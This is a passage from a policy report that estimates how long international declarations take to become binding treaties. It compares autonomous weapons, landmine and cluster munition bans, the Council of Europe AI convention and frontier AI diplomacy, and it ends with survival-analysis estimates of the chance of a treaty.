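The 163 countries may not all want a treaty, because an "instrument" could also be non-binding. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and Reuters put the number at around 100. Løvold writes that 130 countries have signalled support for a treaty. The CCW has fewer parties than that, so this count must include some states that could not take part in its decisions.

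The number of votes in favour in the General Assembly committee has barely changed since 2023, when it was 164, although the later resolution called for more. The main change is that the United States voted in favour in 2023 and against in 2026. In a forum that works by consensus, losing American support matters more than gaining many other votes would.

### Blinding lasers, the forum's success

The same forum once banned a weapon before any army had made much use of it. Sweden and Switzerland raised the danger of blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the ICRC then gathered experts to study it. On 13 October 1995, at a review conference in Vienna, the CCW's parties adopted a protocol against laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It entered into force on 30 July 1998 and had 111 parties by May 2026.

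A few months before the Vienna conference, Human Rights Watch had publicised American programmes to develop lasers that could damage eyesight. In September 1995 the secretary of defence, William Perry, renounced weapons designed to blind people permanently. The United States had good reason to want others to do the same, because its air force relied on expensive aircraft and highly trained pilots that such lasers could threaten. The lasers were likely to become cheap and portable, and a Chinese company was already offering one for sale.

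The protocol was also very narrow. Armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs, even if one accidentally blinded somebody. The protocol didn't require factory inspections, and no major army gave up a weapon it relied on.

The same conference failed to agree on landmines, which many armies did rely on. The delegates and the consensus rule were the same for both weapons, so the rule alone cannot explain the difference, though it did let the states that wanted to keep their mines block an agreement.

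Autonomous weapons are more like mines than blinding lasers. Armies already use them, in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East according to Reuters, and many more armies want them. Engineers can also add autonomy to almost any weapon, whereas a laser built to blind people has one recognisable purpose.

### Landmines and cluster munitions: leaving the forum

In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. By common estimates, mines were then killing or injuring more than 20,000 people a year, many of them civilians who stepped on one long after the fighting had ended. In October, 50 governments met in Ottawa and declared that they would seek a ban. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting everyone back to sign a treaty by December 1997.

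Austria drafted the landmine treaty, and governments discussed it at meetings in several European cities. Only states that supported a ban were full members of the final conference, held in Oslo in September 1997, and its rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea and the option of a nine-year delay. The other states refused, and President Clinton announced that he would not sign. 122 states signed the treaty on 3 and 4 December.

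Norway copied the method for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Some of the bombs fail to explode and then act much like mines. In November 2006, the CCW's parties declined to start negotiating a ban, and Norway announced its own process on the last day of their conference. In the Oslo Declaration of February 2007, 46 states set themselves a deadline of 2008. They finished the text in Dublin in May 2008 and opened it for signature in December.

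| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 5 October 1996 | 23 February 2007 |
| Opening for signature | 3 December 1997 | 3 December 2008 |
| Years to signature | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Entry into force | 1 March 1999 | 1 August 2010 |
| Years to entry into force | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Major powers outside | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, India |

The two treaties are not among the eight cases because neither weapon was new. Both counts also leave out years of earlier argument in the CCW. Even so, the treaties are the fastest global arms treaties mentioned so far, and their organisers saved time by not waiting for states that wanted to keep the weapon. Governments that did join made real concessions. Britain, for example, had hoped to keep some of its cluster munitions but changed its mind during the last week of the Dublin negotiations.

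The consensus rule can also block proposals from major powers. After the ban on cluster munitions, the United States tried to negotiate a weaker protocol in the CCW that Russia and China might have accepted. In 2011 about 50 states, most of them parties to the ban, rejected the protocol because it would have allowed many of the weapons they had just outlawed.

### Should states do the same for autonomous weapons?

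Reuters reported after the conference that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the CCW. States could hold a separate conference or go through the General Assembly, which can start negotiations or adopt a finished treaty by majority vote. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in April 2013, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text.

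If around 100 states want binding rules, one advantage of writing a treaty among themselves is speed, since they could finish it in a year or two. It could include the bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people. Supporters can also point to the effect of the landmine treaty on countries that never joined. The United States has used almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991, and legal trade in them has nearly stopped. An autonomous weapons treaty might similarly discourage arms companies from selling to its members and make other armies more cautious.

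The main argument against a treaty is that important countries would not join. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against the October resolution, and China did not support it. Japan's government said in 2024 that rules need to be effective, and that this requires countries with advanced technology to take part. 日本時事新聞 extends this argument to Japan's own security, because a treaty without those countries would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

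Mines had done much of their damage in civil wars in poorer countries, so a treaty could help many people even if the superpowers did not join. The countries most likely to stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons include several that are developing or using them now.

Compliance would also be harder to check than it is for landmines. A government can destroy its landmines in front of witnesses, and members of the landmine treaty have destroyed tens of millions. A drone that needs a human's permission to fire may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other.

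Another objection, made in the American working paper, is that autonomy may protect civilians. The negotiators in Dublin partly accepted this reasoning for cluster munitions, because they expected bombs guided by sensors to cause less harm than bombs scattered blindly. Their treaty exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten small bombs if each bomb can detect and strike a single target and can disable itself afterwards. This is a good argument for permitting some autonomous weapons under strict limits, but a weak one for permitting weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict.

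Support for the older treaties has also weakened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. The United States has supplied cluster munitions to Ukraine since 2023. A country that fears invasion may be even less willing to give up autonomous drones, which could let a small army hold off a larger one.

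The new CCW mandate complicates the choice between negotiating a separate treaty and continuing talks in the CCW, because hesitant governments can now argue for waiting until the experts report in 2028. Governments could do both, since CCW talks on cluster munitions continued for three years after other states had signed a ban. A separate treaty would probably slow the spread of autonomous weapons among smaller armies more than it would restrain the major powers. Governments that mainly want the major powers to accept limits have more reason to continue the CCW talks, even though 13 years of talks there have produced no binding rule.

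## Artificial intelligence in general, 2019 to 2026

The only treaty regulating AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and is not yet in force. It opened 5.3 years after governments adopted their first joint principles on AI. It deals with human rights and excludes national defence. No treaty limits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union warned at Bletchley Park in England that such models could cause catastrophic harm. In the 3.1 years since, they have not begun to negotiate a treaty on these models.

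| Counting from | Framework Convention: years to signature | Years to entry into force | Treaty on frontier AI: years waited by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 22 May 2019 | 5.3 | Not in force | – |
| First Council of Europe committee, September 2019 | 5.0 | Not in force | – |
| Mandate to negotiate, June 2022 | 2.2 | Not in force | – |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | – | – | 3.1 |

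The starting text is the set of AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted together with six non-members. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. The link between the OECD's work and the convention is fairly direct, since the convention defines an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD now does.

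The main figure for this case is 5.3 years, the wait for the AI convention. The convention counts because the OECD's principles came from a limited group of countries, and much of that group has signed it, directly or through the EU. For human cloning, the main figure is the wait for a worldwide treaty, even though a European one exists, because UNESCO meant its principles for every country. For an AI treaty that binds China or limits frontier AI, the relevant figure is 3.1 years, and that wait is still open.

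### From principles to a convention

The Council of Europe, which also produced the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, set up its first committee on AI in September 2019. Hoxtell (2025) describes more than two years of preparation in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a history based partly on interviews. The committee studied whether a treaty was feasible, consulted companies and campaign groups, and in December 2021 published a list of possible elements for a treaty.

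A second committee took over in 2022 and received its mandate to negotiate in June. The European Commission then deliberately slowed the talks because the EU was still writing its own AI Act and wanted to be sure that the treaty would not conflict with it. Serious bargaining began only in the spring of 2023, and the negotiators finished in March 2024. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May. The main negotiations took about one of the 5.3 years.

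The Commission and the United States dominated those negotiations. Both preferred a general text that many countries could sign to a stricter one that few would. Companies said little because they saw early on that the treaty would create no new direct duties for them. Campaign groups could comment on drafts, but governments kept them out of the drafting group. The campaigners still won some changes, including a requirement to assess the effects of AI on human rights.

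### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so a country whose laws already do this need not pass new ones. The convention also sets out principles on matters such as privacy, equality, transparency and reliability, and each party decides how to apply them within its own legal system.

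Suppose a city uses software to decide who receives housing benefit. The national government would have to make sure that officials document the system, that a rejected applicant can learn enough to contest the decision, and that an authority can hear complaints. It would also need a way to assess the system's risks throughout its life and, where appropriate, to test it before first use. Many of the duties have qualifications like "where appropriate".

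The convention bans no use of AI, but it requires parties to assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Each party appoints its own independent body to oversee compliance, and reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The convention provides for no international inspectors and sets no limits on how powerful a model may be.

### Companies, security agencies and laboratories

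The negotiators argued most about private companies. The EU wanted the treaty to cover them unless a country opted out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and for companies acting on their behalf, and Canada, Japan and Britain supported that position. Congress had not passed a general AI law, so American negotiators could promise little more than the Biden administration was already doing through executive orders.

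In the final text, the full set of duties applies automatically to public authorities and their contractors. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's register for the treaty, records three declarations so far. The EU, through its AI Act, and Norway will apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures.

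Hoxtell calls this an opt-in system and counts it as an American success. That is broadly right, although a party that declines to apply the principles to companies must still address the risks companies create. Campaigners objected that companies create most of the risks, and that leaving companies to each state's discretion could make the treaty little more than symbolic.

On national security, the two sides' positions were nearly reversed. American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly because that would make it harder for China to join. EU governments had insisted on excluding security from the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The United States gave way, and parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law. The treaty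 does not cover national defence.

The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. This exclusion received less attention than the other two, but it matters a great deal for frontier AI. Many of the worst fears concern what a model might do inside a company before release, or what armies and intelligence agencies might do with it, and the convention mostly does not cover either case.

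### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The convention had 21 signatories in late October 2026, according to the Dutch register. Albania was the most recent, in June.

| Position | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Ratified | European Union (15 May 2026) |
| Signed only: members of the Council of Europe | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
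| Signed only: other states | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |

According to a Council of Europe leaflet, the convention's signatories include all G7 members. This is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy, none of which has signed separately. The EU ratified the convention after the European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

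The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Four more are therefore needed, and unless EU countries start signing separately, three of those must come from the 15 members in the table. Switzerland may be one of them. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes a September conference in Zurich that covered the country's path to ratification.

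The convention could not have been in force in December, although several websites report that it already is. It takes effect more than three months after the fifth ratification, and in late October it had only one. For example, an update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and names Britain, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified, but the register shows no ratification by any of the three.

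The Budapest Convention had the same ratification threshold and entered into force 2.6 years after it opened for signature. If the AI convention received the four ratifications it still needs in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027, after almost the same wait.

### The summits since Bletchley

Governments have discussed frontier AI mainly at a series of summits, which have produced only declarations.

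| Text | Date | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes |

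The signatories at Bletchley agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again. The declaration imposes no legal duties, but the summit led to an international scientific report on AI safety, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test new models.

The Seoul summit came closest to setting specific limits. Sixteen companies made a voluntary promise to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Ministers said they would work on proposals for shared thresholds before the next summit, but the statement issued in Paris nine months later contained none. It was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable.

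The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. In New Delhi a year later, about 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a declaration that emphasised wider access to AI and voluntary cooperation.

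The number of signatories has roughly tripled since 2023, but the texts now focus less on the dangers that prompted the first summit. No summit has given anyone a mandate to draft a treaty, and the next is due in Geneva in 2027.

The United Nations has also kept to non-binding texts. UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the General Assembly passed its first general resolution on AI in March 2024. In 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first Dialogue was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and that the panel's preliminary report presented evidence of human rights violations and harm to women and children. The Dialogue is for exchanging views, and the panel assesses evidence without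 prescribing policy, so either would need a new mandate before it could write a treaty.

### What the Shanghai agreement binds states to

On 16 July, nine days after the Dialogue ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang had proposed it less than a year earlier, on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records, which brought the total to at least 34.

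The agreement is a treaty, but it appears to bind its members mainly to taking part in an organisation. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) gives the aims as promoting cooperation and developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI technology and services as an aim. None of these aims would stop a member from training or using a particular model.

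The organisation might make rules later. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, thinks it could produce binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty. If it did, much would depend on how the Council votes and whether a member could reject its decisions.

WAICO does not change the main figure for this case, because the Council of Europe's convention opened for signature first. WAICO is more like the International Atomic Energy Agency's Statute of 1956, which also created an institution before states had agreed on limits, although the Statute gave the agency inspectors from the start.

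### Calls for binding rules in late 2026

| Date | Proposal | Supporters | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | International oversight of frontier AI | More than 20 countries and the EU | Declaration that asks for binding oversight |
| 26 September | UN framework convention | Singapore | Idea for a treaty |
| 9 November | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries and ten companies | Voluntary commitments |
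| 23 November | Global framework within a year | UN Secretary-General | Appeal to governments |
| 30 November | Manchester Compact | Britain | Proposed international agreement on human control |

Finland and Norway led the September declaration, which governments signed alongside the General Assembly's annual debate in New York. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that the declaration calls for binding international oversight by governments instead of self-regulation by companies. This goes further than the Bletchley declaration, which did not ask for binding rules. Like the 1961 Irish resolution on nuclear weapons, it gives later negotiators a narrower demand to work from. But it does not bind its signatories or start negotiations.

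Singapore, one of the signatories, went further that week. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the Assembly that governments should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He thought it was too late to halt development, because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. Instead he asked for rigorous tests before release, clear limits on autonomous systems and perhaps an institution with some of the IAEA's functions. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey also called for a common legal framework.

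A framework convention may be easier to agree on than detailed limits. The 1992 climate convention, which Garekar gives as a comparison, set no binding national limits on emissions. An AI convention built the same way could open for signature, the point at which this report stops measuring, without limiting any model.

A much smaller group signed the Paris Call. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to allow outside tests of their models "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign.

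Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Governments missed the 2026 deadline he had set for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Guterres is stepping down after a decade, so he will not be in office to press for the AI framework. Hickok and colleagues consider the choice of his successor critical for the UN's work on AI.

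Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to reach agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use as parts of the Manchester Compact. The emphasis on general principles suggests another declaration. The G20 would bring in the United States, China, India and Russia, which most of the other proposals lack, but because it works by consensus, any one of them could weaken the text.

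### The American and Chinese positions

The United States has signed the European convention, the only treaty that regulates AI, but the Trump administration opposes international control of the technology. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." That month the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes in the General Assembly against the proposed members of the UN scientific panel. The government can still endorse declarations that require little of it, as it did in New Delhi. It looks unlikely to ratify the convention, especially since President Trump has rescinded the executive order on which Biden's negotiators partly based their position.

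China supports international governance of AI, preferably through the UN. It signed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but did not take part in the Council of Europe's negotiations. Its government presents WAICO as a response to the wishes of developing countries, which want access to the technology as well as protection from it. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) says that all parties are welcome to join. China's position is friendlier to new institutions than the American one, but a state can support an institution without accepting limits on its own models. Balakrishnan said in September that China remembers missing the industrial revolution and has "absolutely no intention of missing it again."

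The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification, and no treaty has followed. In late September 2026, Garekar described efforts to set up a US-China dialogue on AI safety as "nascent". A July briefing from Brookings, an American research institute, is titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

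### Proposals from international lawyers

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that warnings from the heads of technology companies make it urgent for governments to regulate AI through international law. Harold Koh was the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama.

Magliveras is more interested in who would draft a treaty. He asks whether the UN could ignore WAICO if the new organisation had already produced binding rules, and suggests that WAICO's work would have to be central to any text the UN's scientific panel was told to write. This would give China and its partners early influence over a worldwide treaty, and could make the United States less willing to join.

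Governments could instead build on the Council of Europe's convention, whose preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues. But a protocol on frontier AI would have to cover research and national security, which the convention largely leaves out. Membership would be another obstacle. Countries such as China, which are outside the Council and did not help write the convention, can join only after the convention enters into force, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

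## The base rate across the cases

Five of the nine cases in the table below ended in a treaty, and four are still open. For those five, the median time from starting text to signature was 4.8 years. Once the open cases are included, the estimated chance of a treaty within five years is 24 percent by one method and 35 percent by another. With so few cases, either estimate could be badly wrong.

| Case | Starting text | Opening for signature | Entry into force | Years to signature | Years to force | Leading powers |
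|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer space | 13 December 1963 | 27 January 1967 | 10 October 1967 | 3.1 | 3.8 | United States and Soviet Union joined |
| Nuclear spread | 4 December 1961 | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 6.6 | 8.2 | Britain, Soviet Union and United States joined; India refused |
| Partial test ban | 31 October 1958 | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 4.8 | 4.9 | Britain, Soviet Union and United States joined; China and France did not |
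| Biological weapons | 16 December 1969 | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 | 2.3 | 5.3 | Britain, Soviet Union and United States joined |
| Chemical weapons | 16 December 1969 | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 23.1 | 27.4 | United States and Russia joined |
| Human cloning | 11 November 1997 | None | – | 29.1 so far | – | – |
| Cyber norms | 23 December 2015 | None | – | 11.0 so far | – | – |
| Autonomous weapons | 15 November 2019 | None | – | 7.1 so far | – | – |
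| Frontier AI | 1 November 2023 | None | – | 3.1 so far | – | – |

This section has nine cases instead of eight because it counts biological and chemical weapons separately. Three entries also differ from the main figures given earlier. The nuclear weapons entry starts with the Irish resolution of 1961, which called for roughly what the Non-Proliferation Treaty delivered, rather than the declaration of 1945, which called for abolishing the weapons. The cyber entry starts in 2015, when the General Assembly endorsed rules, rather than in 1998. The AI entry covers only a treaty on frontier models, so the Council of Europe's convention doesn't count. Each of these choices is debatable, and a later table gives the results of reversing them.

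### The finished cases alone

The mean is the sum of the waits divided by the number of cases:

(3.1 + 6.6 + 4.8 + 2.3 + 23.1) / 5 = 39.9 / 5 = 8.0 years

The five waits were 2.3, 3.1, 4.8, 6.6 and 23.1 years, so the median is 4.8 years. The mean is 8.0 years, but it would be 4.2 without the longest wait, which was for chemical weapons. If the waits are counted to entry into force, the median is 5.3 years and the mean is 9.9.

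These averages exclude the four open cases, which have already run for a combined 50.3 years, longer than the five finished cases took in total.

### A constant yearly rate

A simple way to include the open cases is to count the years that states have spent waiting, with or without a result, and ask how many treaties came out of them. Epidemiologists do the same with diseases. According to StatsDirect's *Poisson Rate Confidence Interval*, they estimate an incidence rate by dividing the number of events by the time at risk. A finished case contributes the years up to its treaty, and an open one the years up to December 2026:

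rate = treaties / all years waited = 5 / (39.9 + 50.3) = 5 / 90.2 = 0.055 a year

That is one treaty for every 18 years of waiting. If the rate never changes, the chance of a treaty within t years is

1 − exp(−rate × t)

The exponential comes from dividing the t years into very many short intervals. In each interval, the chance of no treaty is slightly below 1. Multiplying these chances together gives exp(−rate × t), the chance that there is still no treaty after t years. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that there is a treaty by then. For five years, rate × t is 0.277 and exp(−0.277) is 0.758, so the chance of a treaty is 24 percent. It rises to 43 percent for ten years and reaches 50 percent after 12.5 years.

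The weak point of the 24 percent estimate is its assumption that a treaty is as likely in year 25 as in year two. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) gives healthy people as an example of constant risk and patients recovering from surgery as an example of falling risk. The chance of a treaty seems to fall over time, like the risk for surgical patients. In the first seven years after their starting texts, the nine cases produced four treaties over a combined 47.9 years of waiting, or 8.4 percent a year. After the seventh year, they produced one treaty over another 42.3 years, or 2.4 percent a year. The seven-year cutoff favors this contrast because the fourth treaty came at 6.6 years, and a rate based on a single treaty is very uncertain. Still, the difference is large enough that 24 percent looks too low for the early years.

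### The Kaplan–Meier method

Medical researchers usually avoid the assumption by using the Kaplan–Meier method, which lets the risk vary freely over time. It produces a running estimate of the share of cases still without a treaty. The estimate starts at 1 and changes only when a treaty comes:

new share = old share × (1 − d / n)

Here d is the number of treaties at that moment, and n is the number of cases still without a treaty just before it. An open case counts toward n until its observation period ends, then drops out without counting as a success or a failure.

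| Years | What happens | n | Multiply by | Share without a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | Biological weapons treaty | 9 | 8/9 | 0.889 |
| 3.1 | Outer space treaty | 8 | 7/8 | 0.778 |
| 3.1 | Frontier AI drops out | – | – | 0.778 |
| 4.8 | Partial test ban | 6 | 5/6 | 0.648 |
| 6.6 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 5 | 4/5 | 0.519 |
| 7.1 | Autonomous weapons drop out | – | – | 0.519 |
| 11.0 | Cyber norms drop out | – | – | 0.519 |
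| 23.1 | Chemical weapons treaty | 2 | 1/2 | 0.259 |
| 29.1 | Cloning drops out | – | – | 0.259 |

The chance that a declaration has led to a binding treaty is 35 percent after five years and 48 percent after seven. It then stays at 48 percent until year 23.

Outer space and frontier AI tie at 3.1 years. The table follows the usual convention for ties and keeps the open case, frontier AI, in the count. Measured in days, the wait for a frontier AI treaty will not exceed the outer space wait until 16 December 2026. Dropping frontier AI just before the outer space treaty instead of just after would give 37 and 49 percent.

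The method also gives a median, the time at which the share falls to one half, but it is nearly useless here. The share stays at 0.519 from the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the chemical treaty brings it below one half, so the median is 23.1 years. Removing any one of the four open cases would lower the median to 6.6 years.

Most of the gap between 24 and 35 percent comes from the long waits. Under the constant rate, each of cloning's 29 years without a treaty lowers the estimate for every period, including the first five years. In the Kaplan–Meier calculation, any wait longer than five years has the same effect on the five-year figure. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is therefore better for questions about the first few years after a declaration.

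### No finished case began after 1969

All five finished cases began between 1958 and 1969, and all four open ones between 1997 and 2023, which is a problem for both methods. Clark and colleagues warn that standard survival methods work only if the cases that drop out are as likely to have the event later as those that remain. Cases that drop out only because they are recent would normally meet that condition, but not if states have become slower at making treaties since the 1960s. Pooling old and recent cases would then overstate the recent ones' prospects.

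Taken alone, the four newer cases produced no treaty in 50.3 years of waiting. The true rate could still be above zero, because a low rate can easily produce no treaties over such a period. According to McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution*, a count of zero is compatible with an expected number of up to 3.69 events at the usual 95 percent level. Dividing by 50.3 gives an upper limit of 7.3 percent a year, or a 31 percent chance of a treaty within five years. The newer cases are therefore compatible with the pooled rate of 5.5 percent a year and with a rate very near zero.

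The split is partly due to the choice of cases, which leaves out the treaties that states concluded after 1996 on landmines, cluster munitions and cybercrime.

### Adding the doubtful cases

| Cases counted | Finished cases: mean | Finished cases: median | Constant rate: within 5 years | Kaplan–Meier: within 5 years | Kaplan–Meier: within 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine above | 8.0 | 4.8 | 24% | 35% | 48% |
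| Non-Proliferation Treaty counted from 1945 (22.6 years) | 11.2 | 4.8 | 21% | 35% | 35% |
| Abolition of atomic weapons added as an open case (81.1 years) | 8.0 | 4.8 | 14% | 31% | 43% |
| Comprehensive test ban added (37.9 years) | 13.0 | 5.7 | 21% | 31% | 43% |
| Four treaties that some or all leading powers stayed out of added | 5.4 | 3.1 | 37% | 47% | 65% |
| Main figures from the case histories | 10.2 | 5.0 | 21% | 33% | 44% |

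If the count for the Non-Proliferation Treaty starts with the 1945 declaration, the time to the treaty grows by 16 years and the rise between years five and seven disappears. The demand to abolish atomic weapons can instead be treated as a separate case, which is still open because no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 ban. Adding that case nearly halves the constant rate but lowers the five-year Kaplan–Meier figure by only four points.

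The comprehensive test ban counts as finished under the rule used here because it opened for signature in 1996. It has never entered into force, so a stricter rule would count it as still open after 68.1 years. The constant-rate estimate would then be 15 percent instead of 21. The Kaplan–Meier figures would stay the same, because the case was unfinished at year seven under either rule.

The results depend most on whether treaties without the leading powers are included. The table has four: the European protocol on cloning (0.2 years), the landmine and cluster munitions treaties (1.2 and 1.8 years) and the Council of Europe's AI convention (5.3 years), which the United States has signed but China has not joined. With these four included, a treaty within seven years becomes more likely than not. They should be included when estimating whether any group of states will sign a treaty, but not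 when estimating whether the states with the technology will accept limits on it.

Even this row depends on which treaties are included. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons also lacks the leading powers and came almost 72 years after the 1945 declaration. Adding it as a fifth treaty brings the constant-rate estimate back down to 25 percent, although the five-year Kaplan–Meier estimate falls only to 44 percent.

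The last row uses the main figure from each case history. It counts the nuclear case from 1945 and the cyber case from 1998, and it ends the AI case with the European convention. These changes roughly cancel out.

### How far off the estimates could be

The constant rate is uncertain because it is based on only five treaties. McMaster University's table gives 95 percent limits of 1.62 and 11.67 for a count of five, meaning that five treaties could plausibly have come from a process that produces anywhere from about two to nearly twelve on average. Dividing both limits by 90.2 years gives a rate between 1.8 and 12.9 percent a year, which implies a 9 to 48 percent chance of a treaty within five years.

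The Kaplan–Meier estimate is looser still. Statisticians commonly get its standard error from Greenwood's formula, which *Actuarial Analysis of Survival after Breast Cancer Diagnosis among Lithuanian Females* sets out: add up d / (n × (n − d)) for every event so far, take the square root, and multiply by the estimated share. After the first three treaties the sum is

1/(9 × 8) + 1/(8 × 7) + 1/(6 × 5) = 0.065

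The square root is 0.255, and multiplying by 0.648 gives a standard error of 0.165. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range of 3 to 68 percent for the chance of a treaty within five years, but according to *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials*, Greenwood's method understates the uncertainty. A common alternative is to calculate the range on a logarithmic scale, which also keeps the limits between 0 and 100 percent. This gives 13 to 75 percent for five years and 21 to 84 percent for seven.

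Even these ranges are probably too narrow. The formulas treat the nine cases as independent, but many of the same governments took part in them, so they carry less information than nine independent cases would. The ranges also account only for chance variation, not for uncertainty about which cases to include.

The data are equally hard to reconcile with the claim that a treaty usually follows a declaration within five years and the claim that it almost never does.

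### Simonelli's 168 agreements

A much larger sample exists, although it addresses a different question. *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006) introduced a database on how states negotiated 170 multilateral agreements in several subject areas. Gilligan and Simonelli complained that researchers knew very little about such bargaining because nobody had collected the data. For each agreement, they recorded how long the negotiations lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part.

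Simonelli's *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (2011) used 168 agreements to test how the length of negotiations relates to the involvement of international and non-governmental organisations, the number of negotiating parties and how long the agreement was meant to last. Security negotiations took longer when an intergovernmental organisation, such as a UN body, had made the first proposal, but negotiations on other subjects were shorter when such an organisation had done so.

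She measures from the first written proposal for an agreement to signature, according to Guest (2023), in *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, while the nine cases are measured from the declaration. Guest's averages from the same data come to about three years. Part of the difference between that figure and the longer waits in the table comes from the later starting point, since a written proposal often arrives well after a declaration. For outer space, measuring from the Soviet request of May 1966 would give 0.7 years, compared with 3.1 years from the Declaration of 1963.

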